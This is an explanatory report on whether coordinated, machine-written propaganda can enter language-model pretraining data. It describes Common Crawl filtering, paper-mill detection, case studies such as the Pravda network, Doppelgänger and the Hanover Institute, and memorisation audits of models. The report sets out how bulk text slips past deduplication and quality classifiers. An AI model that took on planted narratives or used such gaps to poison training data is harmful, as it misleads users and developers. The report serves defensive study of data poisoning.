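# Detecting coordinated, low-quality AI-generated text before it enters pretraining data

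## How web text becomes training data, and what a detector would have to find

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training. During pretraining, a model processes trillions of words and learns to predict each word from those before it. Most of this text, called the pretraining corpus, comes from the public web. Anyone can publish there, and language models have made it cheap to do so in bulk. A government, company or political movement could publish thousands of machine-written articles with the same message so that later models learn from them.

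It is unclear how far one-sided text of that kind can shift what a model treats as true, or whether a developer could find it before training. Scientific publishers have faced a similar problem since the 2010s. Paper mills sell fabricated research papers, and investigators have exposed many of them through unusual style, odd citations and reused templates. Whether the same methods would work on web text depends partly on what developers already do to a page before it reaches a model.

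### From a published page to a training document

Suppose a small news site posts an article about an election. Before the article can enter a pretraining corpus, it has to be found by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages. The most important crawler for language models belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and offers the archive for free. At least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of this archive, according to a Mozilla Foundation count that Common Crawl cites. Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month, and reports that the one for October 2026 contains 2.16 billion pages.

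The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file site owners can use to tell crawlers to stay away. The article's chances of being crawled also depend on how its site is linked to the rest of the web. Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality, which for a domain *v* is the sum of 1/*d*(*v*,*u*) over every other domain *u*, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. A domain scores higher when fewer clicks separate it from the rest of the web. The rank determines how many addresses the crawler samples from each domain, according to *Mixture of questions*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list (Hugo and Nagel, 2023). Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the crawler usually takes only a random subset of a site.

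Link farms are clusters of sites that exist to link to one another. They can inflate PageRank, the older and better-known measure of a site's importance. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes harmonic centrality as harder to game this way. A new network of sites with few links from outside should therefore contribute few pages, although a page on a well-connected site faces no such limit. Nobody judges the article's content at this stage. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), which draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, explains that the organisation deliberately leaves even hate speech in the archive because some researchers want to study it.

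The saved copy is HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page, and it includes menus and advertisements around the text. An extraction program such as Resiliparse removes these and keeps the main text, but it also removes much that an investigator would want. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its newer pipeline with four widely used ones (C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC), none of which extracts metadata such as the publication date. The usual pipeline keeps little beyond the text, its address and the date of the crawl. Common Crawl stores link data and server headers in separate files, so a developer could still retrieve them.

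Pipelines then filter the text using rules of thumb. They differ in detail, but *FLUX* (2026) describes their core design as largely the same, and the steps in *AICC* (2025), another recent corpus, are consistent with this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of models, gives an unusually full account. The researchers first dropped addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. They then removed documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, or repeated themselves heavily, and they filtered for common spam phrases. They used a small classifier to identify each document's language and kept only English text.

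In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much text such filters let through. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens (words or fragments of words) from pre-2023 Common Crawl pages and ran five filters on it separately. Three were single rules. The fourth reproduced the rule set of RefinedWeb, a widely used web corpus, and the fifth was the complete pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline, another widely used corpus.

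| Filter | What it tests | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | A language classifier's score for English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Repeated lines, paragraphs and word sequences | 45.3% |
| Stop words | At least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | The three rules above and others like them | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The RefinedWeb rules, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

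If the three rules acted independently, together they would leave about 6% of the text. The full set of RefinedWeb rules leaves 13%, so the rules must overlap a good deal. For example, a page in Thai fails the English test and also has no English stop words. The rules remove foreign-language pages, lists, menus and gibberish. The election article passes them easily, and so would a machine-written imitation, because current models write fluent English with a normal share of stop words. None of the rules depends on who wrote a text or whether it is accurate.

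The documents that pass the rules still include many copies. At the Allen Institute, 67% of them were exact duplicates. The researchers removed these, along with long repeated passages and near-duplicates, which software recognises by their overlapping wording. This cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. From each cluster of near-copies, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. Removing copies limits the simplest kind of bulk publishing, because only one copy goes forward when 300 sites carry the election article word for word. All 300 versions still go forward if their wording differs enough.

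Removing duplicates also removes some evidence an investigator could use. The same text on 300 sites suggests a common source, but the one remaining copy doesn't show that the other 299 existed. *Olmo 3* acknowledges that the count is lost, but treats a high count as weak evidence that a document is good. That is reasonable for ordinary web text, because people copy what they find useful, but an investigator who suspects a campaign would treat a high count as evidence of coordination.

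The last test is a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the classifier used to build DCLM-Baseline, and the Allen Institute follows it closely. It was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of filtered web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The pipeline keeps the top-scoring 10% of documents. The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles a clear, helpful explanation, and much planted text would take that form.

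Li and colleagues chose among filters by the benchmark scores of models trained on the filtered text. They tried keeping the pages with the highest PageRank, but this did worse than the RefinedWeb rules alone, so they left it out. That was sensible for their purpose, but they did not test whether the filters caught propaganda, and a signal that doesn't improve benchmark scores could still help detect it.

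The remaining documents go into a mix. The Allen Institute sorted its web documents into 24 topics, including "Politics", and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers. It gave more weight to science and software, discarded the lower tiers, and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The model may therefore train on a high-scoring document several times.

The institute began with 252.6 billion web documents, of which 3.15 billion, or about one in 80, contributed to the final mix. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%, which Mohri and colleagues round to about 1%. The share in their own sample is slightly higher, at 2.1%, probably because a small sample contains fewer duplicates.

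None of these steps tests whether the election article is true. The comparison in *CORTEX* marks C4 and DCLM as having no assessment of factual accuracy. Mohri and colleagues, who argue that very large models may eventually do best with no filter, make an exception for false text that looks just like good text. Their example is "The capital of France is Copenhagen", which would pass every rule above. They doubt that the web holds much text like this. To check, they searched their data for rare keywords from exam questions and had a language model, GPT-5 mini, judge whether each matching page supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy they found an average of 2.03 supporting documents against 0.14 refuting ones, and the results in other subjects were similar. This is reassuring about settled academic facts on the web before 2023, but it has little bearing on contested political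 claims or on pages published since machine-written text became common.

### Coordinated, low-quality, machine-written

The text that worries researchers is coordinated, machine-written and low-quality. Each of these properties also occurs alone, though people often treat any one of them as a sign of the others. When a ministry sends talking points to fifty newsrooms and journalists write them up in competent prose, the articles are coordinated but neither machine-written nor bad. A reporter who drafts an accurate article with a chatbot and checks every line has produced machine-written text that is neither coordinated nor low-quality. And plenty of low-quality text comes from people writing alone and in good faith, such as a hobbyist whose web page repeats the same three garbled sentences.

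A polished propaganda essay is harder to classify because "low-quality" can mean either badly written or inaccurate. The essay is grammatical and its argument is easy to follow, but its central claim is false. A reader who knows the subject would therefore call it poor, while a quality classifier, which measures form, would probably give it a high score.

Ordinary filters detect low quality only in a text's form. Baack similarly argues that the filters in popular versions of Common Crawl are simplistic and often target pornography or boilerplate, leaving many other kinds of problematic text in place.

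None of the standard steps tests whether a machine wrote the text, and developers do not regard machine authorship as a fault in itself. After pretraining Olmo 3 on the web mix, the Allen Institute trains it on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills. About 57 billion of those tokens come from sources that the *Olmo 3* paper labels synthetic, mostly mathematics, code, and questions with answers. A filter that removed all machine-written text would also remove material that developers pay to produce.

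Unlike the other two, coordination is a relation between documents, so a single page read alone may give no hint of it. Nearly every step in the pipeline scores one document at a time. Duplicate removal is the exception, but it looks for shared wording, so it misses two hundred articles that make the same false claim in different words. Li and colleagues tested a method that removes documents with similar content even when the wording differs, but it brought no gain on their benchmarks and they did not adopt it.

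Coordination is also often harmless. Hundreds of newspapers print the same agency report, and clinics across a country post the same vaccination leaflet. A detector that found every group of pages with a common source would include these, and someone would still have to decide which groups were deceptive. The detector therefore has to find pages that appear independent but have a hidden common source. Poor writing and signs of machine authorship can be weak clues, since honest pages also have them and a careful campaign may not.

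### Paper mills and the limits of the comparison

The best-studied case of bulk text with a hidden common source is the output of paper mills, which fabricate research manuscripts and sell them, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of more than 400,000 suspect papers over the past 20 years, and perhaps 3% of all papers in biology and medicine. After buying Hindawi, a smaller publisher, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles and closed 19 journals.

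A mill's income depends on volume, which shapes the papers it produces. Scancar and colleagues write that mills probably use templates, with ready-made sentences in which only the specialist terms change, such as the gene or the type of cancer. The listed authors may never have worked together. Papers from one mill often cite others from the same mill, possibly as a paid service. A single article looks like an ordinary, rather dull study, but the pattern becomes visible when many are compared.

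A planted web corpus would share much of this, which is the argument for borrowing the methods. Its producer also needs many documents at low cost, has reason to reuse the same document structure, and wants readers to think that one source is many.

The main difference between journals and the web is how much checkable information comes with the text. A journal submission has named authors, their institutions, references and often an ethics statement, all of which editors can check. They can also ask the authors for raw data or reject the manuscript. A crawler receives only a page, which may have no byline or an invented one and may cite nothing, and the extraction step discards much of the page's context. Methods that analyze the text itself, such as its style or use of templates, work nearly as well on web pages as on journal papers. Methods that rely on authors and references are much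 less effective on the web and would need substitutes, such as links between sites or shared technical details.

Any such method can miss bad documents or wrongly flag good ones, and both kinds of error need to be measured. Scancar and colleagues trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of cancer papers and tested it on 551 papers it had not seen. It flagged 239 of the 276 retracted paper-mill papers in the test set, so its sensitivity, the share of bad documents it catches, was 87%. It wrongly flagged 12 of the other 275 papers, which were presumably genuine, so its specificity, the share of good documents it leaves alone, was 96%.

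Sensitivity and specificity both matter. If an ordinary pipeline discards 99% of all pages, and planted pages are discarded at the same rate as the rest, then as a detector it has a sensitivity of 99%. Its specificity is only 1%, because it also discards 99% of the pages that were not planted, so planted text makes up the same share of the corpus as it did of the crawl. If planted pages are better written than average, they may survive more often. With a survival rate of 5% for planted pages and 1% for the others, one planted page per 1,000 in the crawl becomes about one per 200 in the corpus.

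## Case reports: text published in bulk that could reach language models

Governments, their contractors and a small group of AI enthusiasts have published text in bulk that could end up in a pretraining corpus. The best-known operations are the Pravda network and Doppelgänger, both Russian; Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms; and Hyperstition AI, which openly produces novels about friendly machines. A newer case, the Hanover Institute, came to light in August 2026. Investigators have usually found it easier to establish who published the text than whether the publisher intended it for language models.

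### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, gave the first public description of this network of at least 193 pro-Russian news sites in *Portal Kombat* (2024). Most of the sites carried local news for towns in Russia and Ukraine. Five newer ones targeted readers in Western countries and had "pravda", the Russian word for truth, in their addresses. The "pravda" group has since grown to cover more than 80 countries and regions.

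The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst to trace the sites to TigerWeb, a web agency in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that archived copies of two early sites display TigerWeb's logo, and that the agency's own website shared a Google advertising code with a number of news sites. TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, once worked for a state company that built the web portal of Crimea's Russian-backed government. This evidence does not establish who pays for the network today.

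The sites publish almost no original text. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, articles from Russian news agencies and notices from official websites, and translates them where necessary. The translations contain obvious mistakes. VIGINUM found a French article that turned the name of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, into "The Column". Pravda sites also often misspell BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", which follows the Russian spelling. The network is an imperfect example of machine-written text because much of what it publishes is existing propaganda that software only copied and translated.

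Many accounts put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The figure appears in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard took it from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, an American nonprofit that studies disinformation. That report contains no count for 2024. Its researchers counted the articles on ten of the network's 97 sites over 48 hours in early 2025, found an average of 213 per site, and scaled this up to all the sites and a full year.

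The estimate is rough because the sample is so small. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles. Without it, the same method gives about 2 million articles a year. The researchers separately checked the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. Adding that site to the sample would raise the estimate to about 9 million.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, has published different figures, according to the European news site Pulse-Z. The institute put output at about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million over the year, and at up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. Both the growth and an output of millions of articles a year seem well supported, but the exact figure of 3.6 million is not. Counts of the sites also vary. NewsGuard gives 150, while the American Sunlight Project found 97 distinct sites behind 182 addresses,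 many of which redirect to one another.

Much of this output is duplicated. The American Sunlight Project found identical stories on the sites for North Korea and Syria. Most of the foreign-language sites now have an English option, so one English article can appear at dozens of addresses. Near-duplicate removal should eliminate most of those copies, but not the Polish and Spanish translations.

The operators rely on search engines to spread the articles. In VIGINUM's tests, the French site did not appear among Google's first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but it ranked first for some narrow searches about current events. Links from other websites also help. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles in 44 languages, nearly four in five of them in the Russian and Ukrainian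 editions. The most frequently linked site was crimea-news.com, one of the network's oldest, so many editors may have cited it in good faith as a source of regional news. Links from Wikipedia could raise a site's rank with Common Crawl's crawler.

### Whom the Pravda sites are for

In a February 2025 report, the American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for the mass publishing of propaganda so that language models will absorb or retrieve it. The researchers judged that the network's most likely audience was software, mainly because the network was huge and growing fast while its sites were hard for people to use. The sites had no search function, pictures overlapped, and scrolling often failed. The researchers also pointed to low readership. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and half of the network's 67 Telegram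 channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) adds that the English site has a sitemap, a file that lists the addresses of its pages, so crawlers don't have to discover each page through links. Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 of the English pages by November 2025. DFRLab now considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models.

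The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because each of these features has an ordinary explanation. Most publishers who want visitors from Google provide a sitemap and try to rank well in searches. Broken pages may only reflect neglect, since a contractor paid for volume has little reason to fix problems like the scrolling. VIGINUM attributed the translation errors to careless automation. A small audience can also mean that an operation has failed, and a failed operation can still keep its funding. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

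The network's history is also evidence against the idea that it was designed for language models. VIGINUM traced the oldest sites in the wider network to 2013, and DFRLab found that old and new sites fetch their articles through the same internal software interface. The American Sunlight Project notes that the Pravda sites date from February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, but TigerWeb seems to have extended a system it had used for years. The expansion towards Ukraine and the West began after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

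Another motive is to evade sanctions. The European Union has banned Russian state outlets such as RT and Sputnik, and a site can evade the ban by reposting their material under a different name. DFRLab described this as a purpose of the network in 2025 and reported in April 2026 that the network was still laundering sanctioned media. The American Sunlight Project also considered it possible that the operators want to saturate the web so that people find and cite their claims. Or they may hope that readers who see a claim in several places will come to believe it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

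The most direct statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Moscow and makes propaganda there. In January 2025, he told a Moscow round table that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard treats this as a description of what the Pravda network does, but offers no evidence that Dougan, who is known for a separate set of fake local news sites, runs or advises the network. The remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists by then.

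The operators want search engines to find their pages and seem to care little whether anyone enjoys visiting them. They may now see chatbots as another audience, but no public document from TigerWeb confirms this. Crawlers collect the text whatever the motive, but an operation that only wants to get around sanctions has little reason to adapt to AI developers' filters.

### Doppelgänger and the Social Design Agency

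Doppelgänger is named after its best-known method, building fake copies of the websites of news outlets and public institutions (Georgiev, 2025, of the Center for the Study of Democracy, a Bulgarian research institute). Its operators have also run a news site under their own brand, Reliable Russian News (RRN). The Insider's *France reveals another Russian propaganda network spreading Kremlin fakes to Western audiences* lists Rostec, a Russian state defence conglomerate, as a backer of the operation and Russian military intelligence as a possible one. The US Justice Department named the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, as one of the operators when it seized 32 of the operation's web domains in September 2024.

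The text is a mix of human and machine writing. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that the operation had used OpenAI's models to translate and edit articles and to write social media comments. The total volume is unclear, but Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 RRN pages in 2023. The operators attracted readers with paid advertisements and fake social media profiles, and they also promoted some of the sites that VIGINUM later grouped under Portal Kombat.

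Nothing about this early work suggests that it was meant for language models. A copy of a famous newspaper's website deceives people because they recognise and trust the design. An extraction program discards the design and leaves the fake address in the training data.

*Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report on 73 leaked files dated between May 2023 and April 2026, describes the Social Design Agency's later plans. Under the name Project 2026, the agency planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence both people and chatbots. One proposal was for an Armenian copy of Wikipedia with Russia-friendly material in its most-read articles, two months before the country's election in June 2026. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, created in January 2026, which their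 hosting company had recently suspended.

A planning document for Germany, dated 15 January, mentions 200,000 web pages already created. It also sets two monthly targets: 100 edited articles aimed at search engines, and six AI platforms to "train" with edited articles. This is much stronger evidence of intent than anything about the Pravda network, because the operators wrote it for themselves. "Train" probably means getting chatbots to find or repeat the articles, since outsiders cannot pretrain six commercial models a month. The document establishes what the agency was trying to do, but not how much of it the agency did, because it names none of the German sites and a contractor reporting to its client has reason to inflate its numbers.

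### Glassbridge

In 2024, Google's threat researchers gave the name Glassbridge to a group of four connected Chinese public relations firms. The firms use both open and hidden methods to distribute Chinese state media through networks of sites that look like independent news outlets. They write little of the political material themselves. Google said it had blocked more than a thousand of their websites from its news products since 2022.

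The firms also run newswires that publish press releases for paying customers. One release, from the English-language channel of CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, promoted a documentary on the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War. CGTN timed it to coincide with President Biden's Summit for Democracy in March 2023.

There is no sign that the firms were writing for language models, and the way they built their sites suggests that they gave crawlers little thought. A typical Glassbridge news page uses a script to load the article, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run such scripts. DFRLab checked several of the archived pages and found no article text in any of them. The press releases are ordinary web pages, so crawlers can read them in full. Most are advertisements, so the part of Glassbridge most likely to enter a corpus is also the least political.

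### Hyperstition AI

Aaron Silverbook started Hyperstition AI with the stated aim of influencing training data. A "hyperstition" is an idea that makes itself true by spreading. The worry behind the project is that people keep writing stories in which AI betrays humanity, and models trained on those stories may learn them as descriptions of themselves. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook proposed publishing many stories in which AI behaves well.

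Silverbook based the proposal on a guess that the web held about a billion words of fiction about AI and that the AI misbehaved in 70% of it, which left 300 million words of friendly stories. A language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so doubling the amount of friendly fiction would take about 3,000 books and cost around $7,000. The project received $5,000 from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten.

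The first corpus contains 5,000 novels. Language models tend to lose track of a long plot, so the project gave them the outline of an existing story for each book. In the new *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck has a helpful AI companion. According to Aaron Silverbook, chatbots produced about the first 2,000 outlines by summarising popular out-of-copyright fiction, and most of the rest came from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries. The project also required the models to use three randomly chosen storytelling conventions in each book. Because the novels reuse plot templates, two of them can follow the same outline without having any sentences in common.

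The second corpus contains about 40,000 short stories about a kind of benevolent angel that follows the principles Anthropic has published for its Claude models. A placeholder stands in for the angel's name. Together, the two collections contain about a billion tokens, which would be less than 0.03% of a corpus the size of DCLM-Baseline.

Silverbook put the novels on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, as one compressed file. A web crawler would probably miss the file, so a developer would have to download it on purpose. The second corpus was for an experiment in which Geodesic Research planned to finetune a model on it and give the angel a token absent from the original pretraining data. Hyperstition AI began as a plan to flood the web and became mainly a supplier of labelled material to researchers, who have used it to test whether such stories change a model's behaviour.

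### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website that looks like an American think tank. According to *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, the American advertising firm Piro runs the site and Israel pays for it. The institute published more than 100 articles in under a month, all about Israel, antisemitism and the Palestinians. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) puts the period at little more than a week.

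Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, classified the bodies of all three articles that 404 Media tested as entirely AI-written. This is a small sample, but the prose 404 Media quotes is also stilted and hard to follow. Each headline is a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as "How Much Palestinian Land Has Israel Taken?" The articles have no bylines and cite real sources without linking to them.

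The evidence of intent is good in this case. The site has an llms.txt file, whose only purpose is to help language models read a website. Piro advertises a service called AI Story Optimization as a way to shape how AI presents a client. Its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg wrote on LinkedIn that the firm spent a year learning how models find and combine information from the web. The advertising is mostly about being cited in chatbots' answers, so entry into training data may be a side effect.

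The institute partly discloses its sponsor. Piro has registered with the US Justice Department as the distributor of the material, and every page has a notice of this at the foot. But text extraction could easily remove the notice before training, and the model would then be trained on an unsigned policy paper with no indication of who paid for it.

### The traces each operation left

Investigators exposed the Pravda network mainly through its infrastructure. VIGINUM found that the first five Pravda sites shared a server and a page structure, and used the same icon as 41 sites aimed at Ukraine. Another clue was that one of the network's Telegram channels posted in every hour of the day and almost never more than nine times an hour, which looks like a programmed limit. Ordinary text extraction discards the icon, the advertising code and the time of publication.

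| Operation | Shared text | Shared infrastructure | Publication rhythm | Machine style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | The same articles on many sites, often in translation | Servers, page structure, icon, advertising and analytics codes | Round the clock, with over 1,700 articles a day on the busiest sites | Translation errors such as "BRIKS" |
| Doppelgänger | Page designs copied from real outlets | Web addresses that imitate real ones | Monthly targets in the Social Design Agency's later plans | Some machine translation and editing |
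| Glassbridge | State media stories and press releases | Script-loaded page design on many sites | Some releases timed to political events | None reported |
| Hyperstition AI | Borrowed plot outlines; one placeholder name throughout the second corpus | None hidden; openly labelled datasets | Two large releases | Fully machine-written, with repetitive stories |
| Hanover Institute | Question headlines and a common article format | A single site with a declared operator | Batches of about a dozen articles every few days | Three of three tested articles classified as AI-written |

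## Audits of crawls and training sets

Propaganda that a crawler can reach may still not end up in a language model's training data, because the crawler or a developer's filters may leave it out. Researchers have searched for such text in Common Crawl's archive and some public training sets. The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their training data secret, so outsiders can only look for traces of it in what the models write.

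### Pravda, RT and Glassbridge in Common Crawl

In November 2024, Common Crawl's archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held about 40,000, according to DFRLab, which thinks the crawler had probably started to rate the domain more highly. The site was still adding pages much faster than the crawler collected them.

Forty thousand pages is a tiny part of the archive. Even if a single crawl the size of October 2026's contained all of them, they would make up about 19 pages in every million. DFRLab still expects them to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That could happen on a narrow subject that few others write about, but DFRLab did not count the competing pages on any subject, so its audit does not establish whether it would.

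A count of archived pages can also overstate how much a model could learn from them. For example, the archived copies of Glassbridge's news pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text.

DFRLab then tested whether a model had absorbed any of this material. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. A base model has only been through pretraining, so it extends whatever text it receives, whereas a chatbot, which has had further training in conversation, might comment on the sentence or refuse to go on. If a base model reproduces a long and distinctive passage, its training data almost certainly contained that wording.

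The model completed a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced most of the CGTN press release about the Iraq War documentary, as well as phone numbers and addresses from commercial announcements by firms linked to Glassbridge. It could not reproduce Glassbridge's news articles or anything from Doppelgänger's site RRN, even though the archive held thousands of RRN pages.

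This test could not cover Pravda because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab therefore has evidence that Pravda pages are in the crawl and that a model learned text from RT and CGTN, but no evidence that any model learned text from Pravda.

### What a completion test can show

A successful completion does not show which copy of a text the model learned from. Other sites repost RT's articles, and the CGTN release also appeared on PR Newswire, a large distributor of press releases. Llama may have learned the release from there without being trained on any Glassbridge page.

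A failed completion is even weaker evidence, because models can reproduce only a little of their training data word for word. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could reproduce about 1% of its training data. Larger models reproduce more, and models of any size are more likely to reproduce text that appeared many times in training. DFRLab takes the failure with RRN as a sign that Meta did not train on the archived pages. Meta's filters may well have removed them, but the model may also have been trained on each page once without memorizing its exact wording.

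DFRLab describes individual examples but does not say how many passages it tried, so its results do not give a success rate. A model's ability to reproduce a text also does not show that its answers will present the text's claims as true. A model that can complete the RT article might still answer a user's question by saying that the laboratories never existed.

### Chinese state media in an open training set

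A much larger audit covers text that people wrote, mostly before chatbots existed. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese state media with CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. CulturaX contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. State media are a good test of whether coordinated text survives the usual cleaning because the researchers knew in advance which articles had a common source.

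The researchers used two collections of what they call "state-coordinated media". The first held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

To find copies, Waight and colleagues split every document into overlapping five-word sequences and counted how often each sequence appeared. They then compared pairs of documents using cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), where *a* and *b* are the two documents' lists of counts. The numerator multiplies the two counts for each sequence and adds up the results, and the denominator adjusts for the length of the documents. The score is 0 when two documents share no sequences and 1 when they are identical. If each contains 500 different sequences and they have 100 in common, the score is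 100/500, or 0.2.

The researchers counted any pair with a score of at least 0.2 as a match. This threshold is low, but web pages often surround a copied passage with advertisements and other articles, which lower the score. Two research assistants checked a sample by hand. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying, either between the two texts or from a shared source, and the other judged that 94.8% did. Both found more copying at higher scores.

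More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions matched far more often, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while those that mentioned football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. When the researchers ran the same search with 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles, a collection of similar size, only 0.13% of CulturaX matched.

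Most matching documents share only some passages with the state text, so the 1.64% figure does not mean that 1.64% of the documents are propaganda articles. When the assistants compared the subjects of paired documents, they most often found that at least one had no single subject, usually because the web page combined several unrelated items. Official phrases also spread separately from the articles, as people writing about politics in China adopt the standard wording. However, the two collections cover only part of what the state publishes, and the match rate rose when the researchers instead used articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the national television news.

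CulturaX had already been deduplicated before this search, which still found 3.1 million documents with substantial state wording. Many of them presumably survived deduplication because the copied passage was on an otherwise different page.

Only 12.2% of the matches came from a government domain or one of 3,383 known Chinese news sites, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. A developer who blocked all of those sites would therefore have kept about seven-eighths of the matching documents. The true share from official and news sources may be somewhat higher, because the list of news sites was probably incomplete. The ten domains with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels.

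Comparing the text worked much better than checking the address, but it relied on the some 700,000 originals that Waight and colleagues already had. A developer looking for an unknown campaign would have no such collection. Deleting every match would also remove honest pages that quote an official speech at length.

### Completing phrases with commercial models

Researchers can inspect CulturaX but not the training data of ChatGPT and Claude. For these models, Waight and colleagues ran a completion test with more controls than DFRLab's. They used a regression to select the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated text and about 1,000 most distinctive of other Chinese web text. They then gave five models the first ten words of each phrase.

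The researchers scored each answer by counting the characters one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's ending into the real one, then dividing by the length of the longer ending. They treated a phrase as memorised if this edit distance was below 0.4, which allows for small differences in wording. By this measure, the models had memorised from 3% to almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as large a share as of the ordinary phrases. A stricter limit of 0.2 roughly halved the rates.

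These percentages do not estimate how much state media the models have memorised, because the researchers chose common and distinctive phrases that a model would be most likely to reproduce. The five models tested (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet) are old, although the project's website reports the same test on models that were current when the paper appeared.

A model might also complete a phrase correctly because only one ending is natural. To check this, the researchers calculated the entropy of each opening, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of its occurrences followed by a given ending. The entropy is zero if the same words always follow, and it rises as the endings become more varied. In a sample of 9.5 million Chinese documents, the median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the ordinary ones. The state phrases were therefore harder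 to guess, which makes memorisation the better explanation.

Many of the phrases, however, are official slogans, such as calls to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses", which a model could learn from any page that quotes them. To test whether the models had been trained on whole articles, the researchers used 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on a single day. They picked three consecutive sentences at random from each and used the first half as the prompt. They recorded 50 successful completions of 37 different passages, and 26 of the 50 came from Claude 3 Opus.

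These 50 cases vary in strength as evidence. Given the beginning of a 2015 report that China's central bank was cutting interest rates, three of the models supplied the correct new rates of 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits. The prompt contained neither number, though many other news outlets must have reported them. In a passage about the launch of a cargo spacecraft, the second half repeats a sentence from the first, so a model could have copied it from the prompt. Several other passages are messages of condolence from Xi Jinping, which follow a formula. Together, the tests make it very likely that commercial models trained on Chinese state-coordinated text, but they cannot show how much of it the models saw.

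### A search for 306 domains

*The Digital Poisoners*, by Brandizzi, reports a much larger count of Pravda pages. Brandizzi compiled 306 domains from lists by DFRLab and the security company Recorded Future, and searched for them in 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024. Matching documents rose from 3,783 in 2013 to 879,992 in 2020 and 1,966,501 in 2024. Brandizzi calls this a fivefold increase, but the 2024 count is about 520 times the 2013 count.

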